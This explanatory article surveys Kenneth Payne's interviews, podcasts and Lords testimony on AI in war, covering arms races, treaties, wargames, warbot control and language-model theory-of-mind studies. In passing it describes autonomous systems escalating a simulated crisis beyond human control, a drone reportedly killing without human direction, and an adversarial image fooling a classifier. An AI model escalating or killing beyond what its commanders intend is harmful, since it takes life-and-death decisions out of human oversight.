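# Kenneth Payne's interviews, podcasts and public talks on AI and strategy

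## Who is Kenneth Payne, and where has he spoken about AI and war?

Kenneth Payne is Professor of Strategy at King's College London and the author of *I, Warbot: The Dawn of Artificially Intelligent Conflict* (2021). Since 2016 he has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in war at university seminars, on podcasts, to a House of Lords committee and to the press. Over those ten years AI advanced from programs that could each play a single game to language models that can reason through an imaginary nuclear crisis, and Payne's account of what machines can do in war changed with it.

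Kenneth Payne called his move into AI a "serendipitous accident" in a November 2021 podcast with the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute. His parents both served in the Royal Air Force, he said, but he never planned to become an academic or to study war. He left university near the end of his doctorate to work as a journalist (at the BBC, according to the author's note at Parnassus Books) and returned about ten years before the podcast. He was interested in psychology: how minds make strategy, and how war in turn shaped the human mind.

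His four books follow the same route. King's College London, in its profile *Professor Kenneth Payne*, describes one early book as a study of human evolution and modern liberal warfare. *The Psychology of Strategy* (2016) examines how rational American decision-making was in the Vietnam War, and *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) covers strategy from apes to AI. The Strategy Bridge, a military affairs journal, reviewed those two together and began by describing a young field of research that combines neuroscience, anthropology, psychology and behavioural economics. In *I, Warbot*, Payne argues that machines will eventually master fighting battles but will do poorly at strategy, which requires imagination and a feel for other minds. "Warbot" is his word for a weapon system that makes its own combat decisions. *The Economist* and the journal *International Affairs* both chose *I, Warbot*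 as a book of the year.

Payne contributed to the US National Security Commission on AI and has appeared before parliamentary committees in Britain and the Netherlands, according to HCSS, a strategic studies centre in The Hague. RUSI, the London defence institute where he is a Senior Associate Fellow, says he is the specialist adviser on AI to the UK Parliament's Defence Committee. He may also have a commercial stake in the subject. *Meet the Spinouts* (2026), from King's College London, names him as academic lead of Machine Minds AI, a prospective company whose software runs crisis simulations for national security professionals.

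### The vocabulary

Military writers divide war into three levels. Tactics covers single engagements, such as a dogfight between two aircraft. Operations links those engagements into a campaign. An operational commander decides, for example, when to bring up reserves to outmatch the enemy. Strategy means deciding what the war is for and how to make an opponent yield. Payne described the strategic level to the Carnegie Council as a set of questions about minds: what the enemy is thinking, what it intends, how hard it will fight to keep what it has, and what one's own side even wants.

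He borrows more of his terms from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Clausewitz's followers distinguish the nature of war, which is always human, violent and political, from its character, which is how it looks in a given period. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones changes the character of war. Payne thought armies would probably come to value technical skill in their officers above physical courage, which would also change its character.

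Whether AI can change the nature of war is more contentious. Payne said in the Carnegie podcast that it would in one respect, because until now every decision in war has come from a biological mind. He still expected war to remain something humans do to humans, with all the emotion and chance that brings. A stricter follower of Clausewitz could reply that who or what makes the decisions affects only the character of war, so long as people still supply the political purpose. The disagreement depends largely on how central decision-making is to war, and a psychologist will naturally consider it very central.

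Clausewitz's "genius" is a commander's ability to decide well with poor information and under danger. Payne says such a commander is not paralysed by chaos and knows almost unconsciously what to do. Clausewitz had no science to explain this ability, and Payne regards him as a psychologist who wrote before psychology existed. Payne cheerfully admitted that he had little interest in the details of Napoleonic battles.

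Deterrence means threatening an opponent to stop it from acting, and compellence means threatening it to make it act or give something up. President Kennedy used both in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He tried to deter an attack by warning that he would answer any missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union, and his naval blockade was part of an effort to compel the Soviets to remove the missiles. Either kind of threat works only if the opponent believes it and would rather comply than have it carried out. For that reason, Payne told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that deterrence and escalation are psychological as well as material.

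In his recent simulations, Payne gave AI models an escalation ladder, a ranked list of moves in a crisis, that ran from diplomatic protest and surrender to full strategic nuclear war, as Tech Newsday reported in *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). His favourite example of rapid escalation is an older tabletop game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which as far as he knew involved no computers. People played the United States and its allies against China, and the organisers told them to imagine that both sides had handed some strategic decisions to machines, in different and uncertain proportions. Players tended to assume that the enemy's machines had more freedom to act, so they felt pressure to strike first, and the crisis escalated fast. Payne told the Carnegie Council that he did not know whether real events would go that way and that the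 question needed many more experiments. He also described the game to the House of Lords.

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce language and reason in it. In the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. GPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, could play only one game, whereas a language model can reason about any crisis that can be described in words, including what an opponent has said and may be hiding.

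### The Oxford talk of 2016

Payne set out his starting position at a lunchtime seminar in Oxford, well before *I, Warbot*. OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, dates the seminar to 1 November 2016. The university posted the audio of *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 5 December, with a rough transcript.

Payne argued that there have been only two revolutions in strategy. The first came when early humans evolved language and theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends. Strategists have relied on both ever since. AI is the second, because it introduces decisions not made by an evolved mind.

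His case for the first revolution starts with the advantage of numbers. He drew on two laws of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Where fighters pair off in duels, a force's strength grows in line with its size. In a melee, where many can gang up on one, strength grows with the square of its size. Payne gave only the gist, but the mathematics is short. Suppose two forces, A and B, are equally skilled, and each loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still standing:

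dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

So A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. A force of 1,000 that destroys a force of 500 will have about 866 fighters left, whereas a series of even duels would leave it with 500.

Big groups therefore win, but they contain strangers, who are tempted to leave the fighting and dying to others. Payne argued that early human life was so violent that groups suffered if they tolerated shirkers, which favoured people who could cooperate and judge whom to trust. As evidence he used figures compiled by the Oxford researcher Max Roser: 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people in one Californian hunter-gatherer community of the 1840s, against 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 for the world in 2007. The figures are not quite comparable, since one counts violent deaths and the other battle deaths, and one community cannot represent most of human prehistory. Payne did say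 that the pattern held across many archaeological and ethnographic studies, and his argument depends on that being true.

In the talk, Payne cited a 2014 experiment in which two chimpanzees sat back to back and each chose a shape. One won a treat if the shapes matched, the other if they differed. The chimpanzees came very close to the mathematically best way of playing and adapted quickly when the experimenters changed the rewards. Humans did worse. Payne thought this was because the apes followed the rewards, while the humans tried to read each other's minds and outsmarted themselves. He did not conclude that chimpanzees are better strategists, because he thought mind-reading, though a handicap in a narrow game, was what made human strategy strategic. He returned to mind-reading as a test when language models arrived.

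Payne argued that nuclear weapons did not revolutionize strategy. He disagreed with Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, who held that they had, because states could not defend themselves against these weapons and could only threaten punishment. Payne replied that threats of punishment are much older than nuclear weapons, and that the people weighing nuclear threats have the same brains as their ancestors and still misjudge and misperceive.

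When he reached AI, he talked mostly about tactics. Besides AlphaGo, he showed a program that had taught itself to fly a helicopter upside down and another that repeatedly beat a retired US Air Force colonel in simulated air combat. He was not much worried about a general AI with motives of its own, and pointed out that robots still struggled to open doors. Yet he thought veteran AI researchers were too pessimistic about their field, since even the "toy universes" in which their programs excelled could be very complicated. He also predicted that armed forces would need fewer people and that the speed of machines would push humans out of decisions to fire.

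### The record of his appearances

Only the Oxford talk, the Carnegie podcast and the 2023 Lords session have transcripts long enough to follow his reasoning. The Swedish association Society & Defence published its interview as an undated written Q&A when *I, Warbot* was new. Two podcasts are available only as audio with a short description: Lethal Autonomous Weapons (2021), made by a research project on war crimes, and Hurst Publishers' *I, Warbot, with Kenneth Payne*. King's College London summarised a third, with quotations, in *How cyber operations, social media and artificial intelligence are changing warfare* (2022).

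It is less clear what he said in his speech at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. According to a biography that HCSS wrote later, he outlined what language models "able to interpret and anticipate human decision-makers" could mean for strategy. If that is accurate, he was discussing the subject a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model he would discuss with the Lords. But HCSS may have made his point clearer in hindsight than it was at the time.

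Only abstracts are available for his recent talks, one on OxTalks for *AI in strategic decision-making* and a nearly identical one from King's College London for *Shall we play a game?*. According to both, he would present early findings on a "machine psychology" that partly resembles human psychology. His study of language models in simulated nuclear crises made the news in February 2026, and outlets including Common Dreams and Tech Newsday quoted him.

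| Date | Venue | Subject | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2016 (posted 5 December) | Changing Character of War seminar, Oxford | Strategy from apes to AI | Audio and transcript |
| 17 November 2021 | Carnegie Council podcast | AI and the nature of war; culture; arms racing | Transcript |
| 24 November 2021 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons podcast | Autonomous weapons and military strategy | Audio, 33 minutes |
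| Undated, soon after *I, Warbot* | Society & Defence, Sweden | Tactics and strategy; small states; rules for warbots | Written interview |
| 10 March 2022 | "WORLD: we got this" podcast, King's College London | AI in present-day warfare | Summary with quotations |
| August 2022 | "AfterWords" podcast, Hurst Publishers | *I, Warbot* | Audio |
| 8 November 2022 | Changing Character of War Centre, Oxford | Empathy and imagination in strategy | Listing in OxTalks |
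| February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | Language models and strategy | One line in a biography from HCSS |
| 20 April 2023 | House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (his second appearance) | Escalation; safeguards; GPT-4 | Corrected transcript |
| 18 February 2025 | All Souls College, Oxford | AI in simulated crises | Abstract in OxTalks |
| 9 June, year not given | Defence Academy, Shrivenham | AI in simulated crises | Abstract from King's College London |
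| February 2026 | Press, including Common Dreams and Tech Newsday | Language models in nuclear crises | Quotation in news reports |

The record has no entries for 2017 to 2020, although *Strategy, Evolution, and War* came out during that time. The only entry for 2024 is not an interview but a recording of Helen Lloyd reading one of his essays, which the magazine *Engelsberg Ideas* released under the title *Kenneth Payne asks*. The 2025 entry is based on an abstract, and there is just as little material after February 2026. Hardly any of his spoken words are on record between the Lords session of April 2023 and the headlines of February 2026, the period when he went from reading other people's tests of language models to running his own.

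## Why does he expect an arms race in military AI that treaties will not stop?

Payne told Society & Defence that AI is a general-purpose technology for making decisions, closer to electricity or writing than to a sword or a catapult. Writing let people record their thoughts, share them and accumulate facts in ways that oral traditions could not, and this changed war along with much else. He expected AI to change war at least as much.

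He was still wary of hype. He said in the Carnegie Council podcast that somebody in strategic studies is always announcing a revolution, because people have books to sell and careers to make. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, reportedly thought the atomic bomb had made everything he had written redundant, yet people still find his work useful. Payne was equally impatient with people who say that nothing ever changes. He thought both camps looked only at the technology and neglected the societies that imagine it, pay for it and decide how to use it.

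### From uncertainty to an arms race

In combat, the side that decides faster tends to win. Payne asked his Swedish interviewer to imagine two fighter jets, one that thinks 100 times faster than a human and another that thinks 102 times faster. The second will win most of the time, so being nearly the best is worth little. But nobody knows how large such gains will be in a real war, or which states will be good at obtaining them. A government that sees a rival investing in military AI has to guess, and guessing too low could be disastrous, so it invests too. The rival notices and invests more. This is a security dilemma, in which each state arms out of fear of the other even if neither wants a war. Payne thought this was a fair description of the debate in both Washington and Beijing. He said that whether there should be an arms race was a separate issue, "but I think there is one".

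Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who wrote *Army of None*, disagrees. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that AI, unlike a missile or a tank, has mostly civilian uses. He borrows the scholar Michael Wallace's definition, under which a rivalry is an arms race only if competition makes two or more states raise their military spending abnormally fast. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military research on AI in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", a contest over who can put the technology to use.

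Payne accepted that AI has many uses but said that one of them is fighting. The same algorithm can learn to spot a tumour on a scan or a tank in a forest, and a state that fears the military use will not be reassured by the medical one. By April 2023 he was blunter, saying in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), "There is an arms race afoot."

Scharre is right about the definition, but his test has little bearing on Payne's argument. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 per cent, the Pentagon would have had to add $70 billion in a year, fourteen times the 2020 figure for AI. Software is cheap compared with battleships, and a state can fear what a rival's software does without knowing what it cost. Scharre himself calls the situation a security dilemma. He worries that states will skimp on testing and will automate more and more to keep up, until battles move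 too fast for humans to control.

The two men differ over whether to use the phrase "arms race". Scharre wants governments to avoid it, because talk of a race encourages others to take shortcuts. Payne told the peers that he knew of this worry but was willing to use the phrase anyway. His own theory should perhaps have made him more cautious, since it holds that fear of the rival drives the spiral. He did warn the committee against demonising the other side. He said that China believes it lags behind the West in AI, and that Russia's army had turned out to be weaker than many had feared.

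### The RAND game

Payne said that doubt about the enemy's machines drove players in the RAND tabletop game to escalate first. In its summary of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the report on the game, RAND instead attributes the inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. Players also signalled resolve by switching their systems to different autonomy settings. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways humans did not expect and could not manage, and that it was "a different game" once people had been killed.

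Neither account mentions that doubt. Burgess Laird, another of the report's authors, made an argument close to Payne's version in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He argued that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden and crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. But Laird was discussing a future crisis between the United States and Russia, and he did not present this as a result of the game. Payne said in 2021 that he was speaking from memory. He may have been recalling a finer point of the full report, or he may have confused the game's results with the reasoning around it. In either case, one exploratory game is weak evidence for a general claim about how states behave.

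The remedy depends on the cause. If speed was to blame, armed forces could build in delays. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer who gave evidence to the House of Lords alongside Payne, described the "speed bumps" that slow automated trading on financial markets. He said a regulator can impose them on every trader, but nobody can impose them on an enemy in war. If the cause was doubt about the enemy's machines, each side would have to show the other how much it had delegated to machines, and Payne does not believe anyone could check this.

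### Why he thinks treaties would fail

A treaty has to specify what it forbids, which is hard when AI covers so much. Payne calls it a great marketing term for a wide range of techniques, which armed forces use for tasks from delivering lethal force to sorting out pensions. A treaty could instead ban only letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions, but he thinks the line between their decisions and human ones is already blurred. The pilot of an F-35, an American-made fighter jet, pulls the trigger, but chooses from what the aircraft's software has assembled from its sensor data, partly by machine learning.

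Cheating would also be easy and hard to detect, and the greater the military advantage, the more tempting it would be. A secret nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants, while AI needs computers and scientists, which every advanced economy already has. Payne told the Carnegie Council that a state is only "one upload away" from turning a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. He gave the peers the example of a drone that had reportedly killed someone in Libya without human direction. Outside observers could not establish whether it had acted alone or who had delegated authority to it.

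He took the same view of the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, which he told the House of Lords was "wholly unrealistic". Lord Browne, a committee member, suggested that governments could take control of AI, citing nuclear weapons as a precedent. Payne answered that nuclear weapons require rare metals and centrifuges, whereas anyone with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, could get around Italy's recent ban on a language model. He disliked this conclusion and said he was "arguing against what I want to argue".

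These reasons count heavily against a general ban on autonomous weapons, which Scharre also considers unrealistic, but less against narrower measures. Payne thought it fairly straightforward to keep humans in charge of launching strategic nuclear weapons, because an intercontinental missile takes about 20 minutes to arrive and the consequences are vast. James Black of RAND Europe told the same session that Britain had renounced one kind of anti-satellite missile while acknowledging an arms race in space. Scharre proposes joint declarations, codes of conduct and more openness about how states test their systems.

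Payne's point about concealment also needs qualifying. He told the peers that leading AI work was concentrated in the United States and China, and that British universities needed more computing power. If the best systems take that many resources to build, training one is harder to hide than copying it.

He has also been involved in efforts to write rules. Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Payne* lists him on a panel about international governance at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and HCSS names him as a member of the summits' global commission.

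### The campaigners' case

Payne told Society & Defence that campaigners against "killer robots" concentrate on the prospect of a machine killing without human intervention and ignore the rivalry and technical pressures that lead states towards such machines. He said their answer therefore "floats free" of both.

In a 2015 open letter, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes, AI and robotics researchers gave a diagnosis very close to Payne's. They thought an arms race virtually inevitable once any major power pushed ahead. But they said the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and concluded that governments should prevent it. In *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023), the campaign group Drone Wars UK sees "no advantage to any nation in entering into a high-tech arms race", least of all for countries such as Russia that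 lag behind in technology. It also sees no reason to think Russia less inclined than other nations to obey the laws of war, and points to Western war crimes in Kosovo and Iraq. Payne, by contrast, expects some societies to be "more cavalier" about trusting machines and to pressure their competitors into following.

The group's first point gives governments a reason to look for a way out of the race together, but it does not answer Payne. States can still enter a race from which nobody gains if each is afraid to be the only one holding back. The Lords committee, which heard 35 witnesses according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), was more hopeful than Payne. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's final report made "an effective international instrument" the key goal, whether as a binding treaty or in some looser form. Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK complained to the magazine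 that the British government was "racing ahead to develop autonomous weapons regardless of the risks they pose".

Dear, by contrast, had told the committee that a friend once challenged him to name a single major AI project that had made a significant difference, at scale, to how British forces fight, and that he could not. This counts against Burt's view, and also Payne's, at least for Britain in 2023. Payne spoke of a "phoney war", in which experts debated swarms of a thousand drones while a small experimental RAF squadron was firing its first missile from a drone.

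### Keeping control of a warbot

A state that won the race would still have to control what it had built. British officers practise mission command, in which they tell a subordinate what to achieve and leave the method to the person closest to the action. This works because the two share training and culture, and because one human can imagine what another will do. Even so, subordinates sometimes don't do what their commander wanted, which social scientists call the principal-agent problem. Payne told the Carnegie Council that AI puts this problem "on steroids", because a commander cannot empathise with a machine.

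Payne listed several ways military AI could go wrong. In complicated, tightly connected systems such as the Chernobyl reactor or the Challenger space shuttle, one failure sets off others faster than anyone can foresee, however many safety features the designers add. An enemy will also try to fool the machine, which Payne calls spoofing. Researchers once got a computer to confidently identify a turtle as a rifle by altering the picture in a way no human eye would notice. The same error would be serious in a weapon sent to find people with rifles.

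He thinks the hardest problem is that commanders do not always know exactly what they want. They change their minds as the battle unfolds, when the machine is already deployed with its old instructions. They may also pass on assumptions they do not know they hold. Language models, which take orders in ordinary words, have since made it easier to tell a machine that the plan has changed, but it may still not do what its commander intends.

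If the machine kills the wrong people, it is unclear who should be held responsible. Under existing rules, a commander must give lawful orders and a subordinate must refuse unlawful ones. But Payne doubted that a junior commander who unpacks a weapon and follows the instructions, without having studied its algorithm, would be to blame. He expected responsibility to move towards manufacturers and governments. He told the House of Lords that punishing a company or a ministry is at least conceivable, but that he could not see how restorative justice would work after a machine had committed a war crime.

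At the end of *I, Warbot* Payne offers three rules, which he modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and went through with Society & Defence:

1. A warbot should kill only the people "I" want it to kill, and as humanely as possible.
2. It should understand my intentions and find creative ways to achieve them.
3. It should protect the humans on my side, sacrificing itself if necessary, but never at the expense of the mission.

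Payne was not sure that his three rules answered anything. The first depends on who "I" is and when that person decides, and in the middle of a battle nobody may know who needs to be killed. The second restates an old problem in AI research, which is easy enough to solve for a simple tactical task but harder for anything larger. The third departs from Asimov, whose robots must put human life first. No general would order humans to save their own side's soldiers at all costs, as a commander would be doing if he gave a machine that order.

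### Standards under pressure

Payne made a similar point in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. The meeting was meant as a first step towards international rules, and AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023) reported that the United States and China were among 50 countries attending. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. Payne says in the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023) that civilian life is a constant effort to minimise risk, but that in war "you have to take risks." The video ends with Jörg Vollmer, a retired general, promising that the machine will not decide.

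Two months later Payne told the House of Lords he suspected that the public would hold machines to a higher standard than soldiers in choosing targets and limiting harm, as it seems to do with robotic surgery and self-driving cars. But he expected rivalry to partly outweigh that demand for safety, leaving weapons with less exacting standards than transport or healthcare.

Dear, by then at the technology company Fujitsu, thought existing law was enough. It already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and keep the harm to civilians proportionate. He proposed testing humans in a simulator to measure how often they get such decisions wrong, then putting machines through the same scenarios. If the machines wrongly struck less often and wrongly held back less often, he thought it would be unethical not to give them the authority. He imagined a bereaved parent suing the Ministry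 of Defence for withholding it. If a machine then misbehaved, investigators would ask, as they do about a rogue soldier, whether the training was right and whether anyone had checked before delegating.

Payne replied that some machines will do things no human does, so there is nothing to compare them with. No soldier is the equivalent of a swarm of 10,000 drones. The law also hides a conflict between the moral idea that everyone has a right to life and the moral idea that commanders must sometimes weigh one number of deaths against another. Humans fudge this, and he saw no straightforward way to code that. Other witnesses doubted that machines could pass Dear's test. According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*, legal experts and software engineers said that the AI of the time could not make sense of the complicated context of combat.

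Dear's test is sensible where a task is narrow and the errors are easy to count, and anyone who would forbid a safer machine should have to explain why to the people harmed without it. But the test helps only if armed forces apply it in full. Scharre recalls the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose developers, rushing to meet a funding deadline, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard. The hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Fear of a rival would probably not have made the developers more patient.

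Payne was equally doubtful about "meaningful human control", which many diplomats and campaigners now say they want to preserve. He called it the last trench in a long retreat, from humans making each decision, to humans supervising, to something vaguer. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles already acts too fast for anyone to approve each shot. When asked whether someone could write a guide to where human control is needed, he said that people in the calm of Westminster might think differently once they were losing a war. He wanted a commission of ordinary citizens, like the one Ireland set up on abortion, to discuss such questions.

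### Client states and submarines

States that cannot build advanced AI will have to buy it, and Payne thinks this will make them dependent on the seller. Buying arms has always created some dependence, but Iran kept its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after buying them. A weapon whose main advantage is its software, however, loses that advantage without updates. The buyer cannot see the code, and Payne told Society & Defence that the seller could stop updating the weapon or even reprogram it to prevent uses the seller dislikes. He thought small but technically advanced countries such as Singapore and Israel would do well, while those with large armies and older equipment, such as Egypt and Nigeria, would struggle.

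Dear gave the House of Lords a reason for sellers to control exports of fully autonomous weapons tightly. Exporters can sell capable weapons fairly freely today because many buyers lack the training to use them fully, but a fully autonomous weapon would perform as well for the customer as for the country that made it. Britain could be both a buyer and a seller of such weapons. Payne expected the gap between Britain and the United States to widen, and he suggested that Britain develop its own large AI model.

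Payne also worries about Britain's nuclear weapons, all of which depend on submarines staying hidden. AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of noisy data, and the sensors that collect such data are improving. The United States also has bombers and land-based missiles, so Payne thought no enemy could expect to destroy its whole arsenal in a first strike. Britain has neither, and North Korea's small force is even more exposed. Payne said in the Carnegie Council podcast that he could not say whether anyone can already find the submarines, because the answer is secret. But when the Lords committee asked each witness for one recommendation, he recommended that Britain think about a second way to deliver its nuclear weapons.

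## Can a machine be a strategist, and why did he reconsider?

Payne expects states to race for machines that would fight battles, such as jets that think faster than any pilot, but in 2021 he did not think a machine could work out what the battles were for. He told the Carnegie Council that AI was "a brilliant tactician but a bit of a duffer" at strategy. His interviewer had just summed up his book as arguing that AI could never be a true strategist, but Payne limited his claim to the systems of the day by adding "for now, at least".

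Payne told Society & Defence that AI, as people then understood it, was like "a highly polished version of a calculator". A calculator suits tactical problems such as moving vehicles, directing fire and keeping units supplied, because these are narrow tasks that an algorithm can rehearse repeatedly, much as soldiers do in training. As a commander's view widens, the job calls for creativity and flair, and he did not see how anybody could program those.

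### AlphaGo and the toy universe

His main example was AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. At one point the program made a move that neither Lee nor the watching experts expected. People gasped, and some credited the machine with intuition, even genius. As Payne told it, Lee went up to the roof for a cigarette, then came back and lost badly.

Payne thought "intuition" was the wrong word for how AlphaGo plays. The program searches a branching tree of possible moves and replies, uses rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches, and picks the move with the highest value. He said the computer that looks furthest ahead wins, but that understates AlphaGo's ability. Its rules of thumb were neural networks that had learned, from human games and from games against itself, which moves were worth considering. That is closer to a strong player's feel for a position than to brute force.

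His larger point doesn't depend on how the program chose its moves. Computer scientists call Go a toy universe because it leaves out most of the mess of real life. It has a vast number of possible positions, but both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and nobody disputes who has won. Payne compared Go with flying a fighter aircraft, where one side moves, the other responds, and a fast and accurate machine has the advantage.

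Strategists have to answer different questions. Payne's examples included what our goals are as a society and what it would take to make an opponent back down at this moment. No search can find what a society's goals should be, because there is no agreed way to score them. The second question has an answer, but it depends on what the opponent is thinking.

### Strategy as empathy

Payne called strategy "a game about empathy". He cited Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war, who advised commanders to know themselves and their enemy. Empathy in this sense need not be kind, since a leader uses it both to inspire followers and to anticipate an adversary's moves and defeat him.

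Payne's model was President Kennedy. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told his aides to consider what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was thinking and not to back him into a corner. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, wanted to invade Cuba. Kennedy asked him how Khrushchev would respond, and LeMay said he would do nothing. In Payne's telling, Kennedy was so taken aback that he asked again and got the same answer, and LeMay's influence on strategy more or less ended after that. LeMay had failed at what Payne considered a fairly basic step, asking what the other side will do next. The Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and Payne thought they would probably have used them against an invasion.

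The story explains what empathy is for, but it does not show a difference between people and machines, because LeMay was human too, and a very experienced commander. Payne admitted that human mind-reading is "pretty patchy" and that Kennedy's own record with Khrushchev was mixed. To be useful to a president, a machine would only have to read minds better than the general in the room.

### What he forecast in 2021

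Payne told the Carnegie Council that there would be "scope for human involvement" at the strategic level "for the duration of my lifetime". He thought we were "a very long way" from artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI with motivations of its own, or with superhuman powers of thought that it could use on our behalf. He found it entirely plausible that a machine would take over at the operational level. But he said "there has to be a firebreak" between that level and strategy, where humans take over, though he did not know where it was.

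"Scope for human involvement" requires little, since a president who merely approved a machine's plan would satisfy it. The firebreak sounds more like a requirement than a prediction, and Payne gave a reason to doubt that it would hold when he told Society & Defence that strategy would essentially remain human "at least where there is time and space". If autonomous systems escalate a crisis very quickly, there may be no time, and the side that leaves humans out for longest may have an advantage.

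He expected strategists to work in human-machine teams for the next decade or so, with people and AI systems reaching decisions together. Armed forces mostly pictured such teams at the tactical level, such as a piloted aircraft flying with an uncrewed "loyal wingman". Payne wanted them to think about teams at the strategic level, and he took his examples from games and the arts. In centaur chess, players test their ideas on a powerful computer before they move. One choreographer designed ballets with an algorithm that had analysed hours of footage of dancers and suggested steps he might not have thought of. A musician Payne liked improvised alongside an AI. In the Swedish interview, Payne described a more modest role for AI, filtering incoming intelligence for human commanders, which is closer to decision support than to partnership.

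Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, which is a discouraging precedent. The choreographer's position is more secure, because a machine can suggest any number of steps but somebody still has to decide which of them make a good ballet.

### Why GPT-4 gave him pause

On 20 April 2023 the chair of the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee asked how AI would affect the speed of escalation. Payne replied that a year earlier he would have said that machines are very different from people and calculate the odds differently, and he would have cited AlphaGo's strange moves. But language models had given him "some pause for thought". He pointed the peers to a recent Stanford University paper in which GPT-4 had "sailed through" the kind of theory-of-mind tests psychologists give to children, showing, he said, the understanding of a ten-year-old. He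 was careful to call it one paper, but said that "at least on the surface of it" there was some overlap between how machines and people gauge other minds.

He almost certainly meant *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), by Michal Kosinski of Stanford. Kosinski used false-belief tasks, short stories in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. Children who have not yet developed theory of mind tend to say that Sam expects popcorn, because they know it is in the bag. Older children realise that she expects chocolate.

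Kosinski had the models complete sentences about the story. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, predicted "chocolate" with 99 per cent probability when the sentence was about Sam's belief, and "popcorn" with near certainty when it was about what she would see when she opened the bag.

Assistants who did not know what Kosinski hoped to find wrote 40 new stories, in case the classic ones were in the models' training data. Half involved a mislabelled container, and in the other half somebody moved an object while a character was away. To pass a task, a model had to correctly answer all three questions about the story and all three about a version with the objects swapped. The earliest GPT models solved virtually none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 90 per cent and GPT-4 solved 95 per cent. GPT-3.5 nearly always failed when Kosinski shuffled the words of a story, so it was not simply counting words.

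He suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Human writing is full of people who believe different things, and a program that learns to predict it will do better if it keeps track of who believes what. This would also explain why GPT-4 seemed less alien to Payne than AlphaGo, which had learned from board positions.

Payne's figure of ten years was too high. In the March 2023 version of his paper, Kosinski placed GPT-4 above seven-year-olds and did not mention ten-year-olds. Payne may have been thinking of an earlier version, which compared GPT-3.5 with nine-year-olds. In the final version, published in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks and matched six-year-olds.

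The score fell because Kosinski had made the test stricter. He added stories in which the character's belief was true, so a model could no longer pass by merely having learned that people in such stories are always mistaken. A model also had to get eight scenarios right to pass one task. The same GPT-3.5 model that had solved 90 per cent of the tasks now solved only 20 per cent.

### The transparent bag

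Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist, had raised this problem two months before Payne spoke to the Lords. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made the popcorn bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. The model did lean towards the correct answer, popcorn, when Ullman tested the transparent bag indirectly, with a sentence about what Sam loves eating.

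Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine knows that 5 × 5 is 25 but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised some answers rather than learned to multiply. But Ullman tested GPT-3.5, and Payne was talking about GPT-4. The failures may also have had a fairly simple cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story bit by bit and found that models often missed the everyday inference that somebody who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

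Ullman later returned to the subject in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which argued that researchers were disagreeing partly because they meant different things by theory of mind. Some meant giving the same answers as people, and others meant reaching those answers in the same way. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would pass a well-known test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, but nobody would conclude that the robot knew itself.

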